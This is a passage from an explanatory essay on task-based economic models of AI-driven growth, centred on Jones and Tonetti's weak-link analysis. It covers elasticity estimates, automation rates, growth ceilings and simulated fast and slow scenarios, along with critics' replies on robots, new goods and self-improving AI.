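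They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. A survey of earlier estimates found that average for the elasticity between capital and labour, while newer studies found 0.4 to 0.7. In the model, these figures are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. They also point to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of US business income rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If the elasticity were above 1, the falling price of computing should have raised that share.

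This is good evidence for an elasticity below 1, but not for one as low as 0.3 across the whole economy. The estimates describe how firms combine machines and people, but in hotels and restaurants, how readily customers switch to something cheaper also matters. The shrinking share of American computer manufacturing between 1995 and 2007 implied an elasticity of about 0.9. At that value, the ceiling on US output would be more than 7,000 times the present level, too high to matter in practice, but a tenfold productivity gain in exposed jobs would still raise output only 3.6 times.

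No official statistics measure what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year.

From this rate and the official productivity data, they worked out that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each did. TFP growth then splits into two parts:

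TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Nearly all the growth came from machines improving faster than people, but it depended on giving machines more and more tasks. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the US would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023.

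Those results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If the true automation rate were half the estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the evidence that automation drove growth would mostly disappear. Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the weak link in their January 2026 draft. The minimum lead across all sectors was 5 points a year in that draft and 3 by March.

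### What unlimited software would add

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti asked what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP:

output after / output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. By one estimate, cognitive work, meaning work that people could do remotely on a computer, accounts for about a third. The formula gives these gains.

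| Elasticity | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

A company that got all its software free would save money but still need people to make, sell and deliver its products. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes another version of this example, from an essay by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

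These gains are much smaller than the ceilings because the formula keeps the output of all other tasks unchanged. In the formula, a programmer whose work AI takes over doesn't retrain as an electrician or a carer. If all the freed workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as those already doing them, the gain from unlimited cognitive work would be 78% instead of 19%. The real gain would be less than 78%, since a new electrician also needs tools and a van. But many people would move over several decades, so 19% is too low as a long-run estimate.

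### How fast growth could rise

In the full model, higher output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both research and production. Weak links slow this cycle. Jones and Tonetti simulated it with two rates of machine improvement. In the slow version, machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

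Jones updated the figures in his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he calls the fast version "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. The table compares the drafts.

| Version | Slow: income above trend in 2040 | Slow: income above trend in 2060 | Fast: growth rate in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4% | 19% | – |
| March 2026 | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
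| May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

In the slow version, annual growth rises from 2.0% to about 3% by around 2080. Jones writes in the abstract of his essay that growth accelerates strongly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In the fast version, income per person is 3.2 times its old trend level in 2040 and 23.5 times in 2050.

The fast version is a test of what the model allows, not a forecast. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7% a year, but the US economy has since grown much more slowly on average. Its dates are therefore too early, though a similar acceleration could still begin later.

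Jones and Tonetti also varied the number of tasks that people always have to do. Their examples of tasks that may need people for at least several decades include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. If a few such tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people improve, which is 0.5% a year in the model, but growth explodes if machines eventually do everything. These paths are almost identical for the next 75 years in the slow version, but separate before 2060 in the fast one.

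There is also an intermediate case, in which human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear. Whether growth explodes then depends on a number Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (growth in human productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth in output

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The slow version gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1, and the fast version gives about 2. With the other inputs unchanged, growth explodes only if machines take over more than 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year, and ChatGPT's estimate of the historical rate is 1.7%. No estimate of this type is precise enough to distinguish the two rates, so the model can't be used to determine whether growth would explode if automation continued at its old pace. Its predictions for the next few decades are firmer, because growth rises slowly over that period in either case.

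### Could automation break with the past?

The strongest reason to expect slow change is that earlier inventions never raised US growth for long. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet spread. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, AI might only keep it at 2% for a while longer, though he calls this view pessimistic.

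Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that the past few years have provided information that isn't in data on earlier decades. For example, AI may help scientists find and combine existing work, so research might produce more new ideas for the same spending. The fast version partly addresses this, because in it weak links do not guarantee slow growth if machines improve quickly enough everywhere. But research in that version speeds up only through better machines, and progress in AI is not separated from other progress, so the fast version cannot represent an AI that mainly improves itself.

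Self-improving AI would have to affect physical work to raise the ceiling much. Coey suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, a workforce that companies could expand by buying computers. Even an unlimited number would do only cognitive work, for which the formula already gives a gain of 19%, or at most 78% if everyone else can move. Digital workers could exceed that only by designing better robots or finding ways to make physical work unnecessary.

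Coey also objects that innovation in the model helps every task at once, even though companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) supports his objection with a model in which machines improve by collecting data on the tasks they do. When tasks complement each other, firms put extra capital into the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading until machines can do everything.

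A hotel chain could pay for cleaning robots that work badly at first in order to record what goes wrong. But companies have always had reasons to automate their most expensive work, and the historical rate of 1.7% a year already includes the results of their efforts. For bottlenecks to disappear faster than that, AI has to make research on automation more productive, or higher wages in the bottleneck jobs have to make that research more profitable.

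Jones and Tonetti also treat people and machines as alternatives within each task. In practice, AI can also help a person do a task, as when a good warning system helps a nurse, who may then prevent more deaths. If AI made people 20% more productive in all the weakly exposed work, every ceiling would rise by 20%, but the savings measured in nursing so far are closer to 3%.

### If robots can do the physical work

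The blogger at Bayesian Investor thinks the argument about elasticities will soon be irrelevant. He expects general-purpose robots that work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks robot software can already learn about as well as people can, and that the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. People would then no longer be the weak links, although energy might be.

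He is right about the logic. As w approaches zero, the ceiling disappears whatever the elasticity. His growth rate can also be roughly checked against the full-automation version of the model, in which output depends only on capital:

growth in output = growth in machine productivity + share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that the US invests 20% of its output, that each dollar of capital produces about 40 cents of output a year, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. If machines did everything and improved by 10% a year, as in the fast version, output would at first grow by 13% a year, which is 10% from better machines plus 8% from investment (20% of 40 cents per dollar of capital) minus 5% for wear. Growth would rise as machines improved, reaching 30% after about twelve years.

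If the robots arrived in 2030, that would be around 2042, so his forecast nearly follows from his date for the robots. But the calculation favors his forecast by assuming that robots alone would produce 40 cents per dollar of capital, as much as today's capital produces with people's help. On the other hand, a society with such productive machines might invest far more than 20% of its output.

The timing of physical automation is uncertain because robots are still too expensive for nearly all job tasks and unreliable at long ones. Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason to expect a long wait, since they are still spreading more than twenty years after the American government's races for driverless vehicles. Progress has been slow partly because a car that drives well nearly all the time can still kill somebody. Rare errors are also dangerous in a robot that lifts patients, but not in one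 that strips beds, so physical work is unlikely to stop being a weak link all at once.

Even with capable robots, other things would limit growth. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics may change slowly.

Economists who agree on how capable AI will become can still disagree about how it will affect long-run growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts and found that their forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

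### New goods and small shares

An analysis that assumes a fixed list of tasks can't easily account for people no longer wanting a service. For example, people can listen to recorded music, which takes no more of the musicians' time as the audience grows. AI might produce similar replacements for some weakly exposed services, such as home entertainment that people choose over going out to dinner.

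New goods of this kind effectively raise the elasticity, which raises the ceiling. Jones and Tonetti report that adding new goods made their model much more complicated but gave many of the same predictions. The historical evidence is mixed. Stagnant services' share of American spending on services levelled off after the 1970s, but health care and hospitality still grew as shares of the economy.

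The need for a service can also disappear. A drug that prevented dementia would remove much of the need for staff to sit with confused, frightened patients at night, even if machines still couldn't do that work. Conversable Economist suggests that AI could speed up research on Alzheimer's disease and other illnesses, and that such gains may matter more for people's lives than the effect on growth.

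Another objection is that the 2% for software reflects spending on its current uses, which may be a small part of what it can eventually do. The formula underestimates past growth for this reason. In 1950, capital earned about 35% of US business income. At an elasticity of 0.3, the formula implies that infinitely productive machines in the tasks they already did would have raised output by only 20%. But TFP rose about 2.4 times by 2023, because machines took over new tasks.

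The 2% is a fair estimate of what free software would add if people used it only where they use it now, but it is a poor guide to what AI could do by 2060. The simulations allow machines to spread to new tasks, but the ceilings for the US and the UK are based on today's 41% and 33%. Those ceilings would have to rise if AI or robots reached jobs that are now weakly exposed.

The economy could still change a great deal under a low ceiling. Coey (2025) argued in an earlier post that total growth can be slow even while large parts of the economy change radically and living standards rise substantially. If the US reached its fixed-proportions ceiling of 2.4, the average person could buy 2.4 times as much of everything, including restaurant meals and nursing care.
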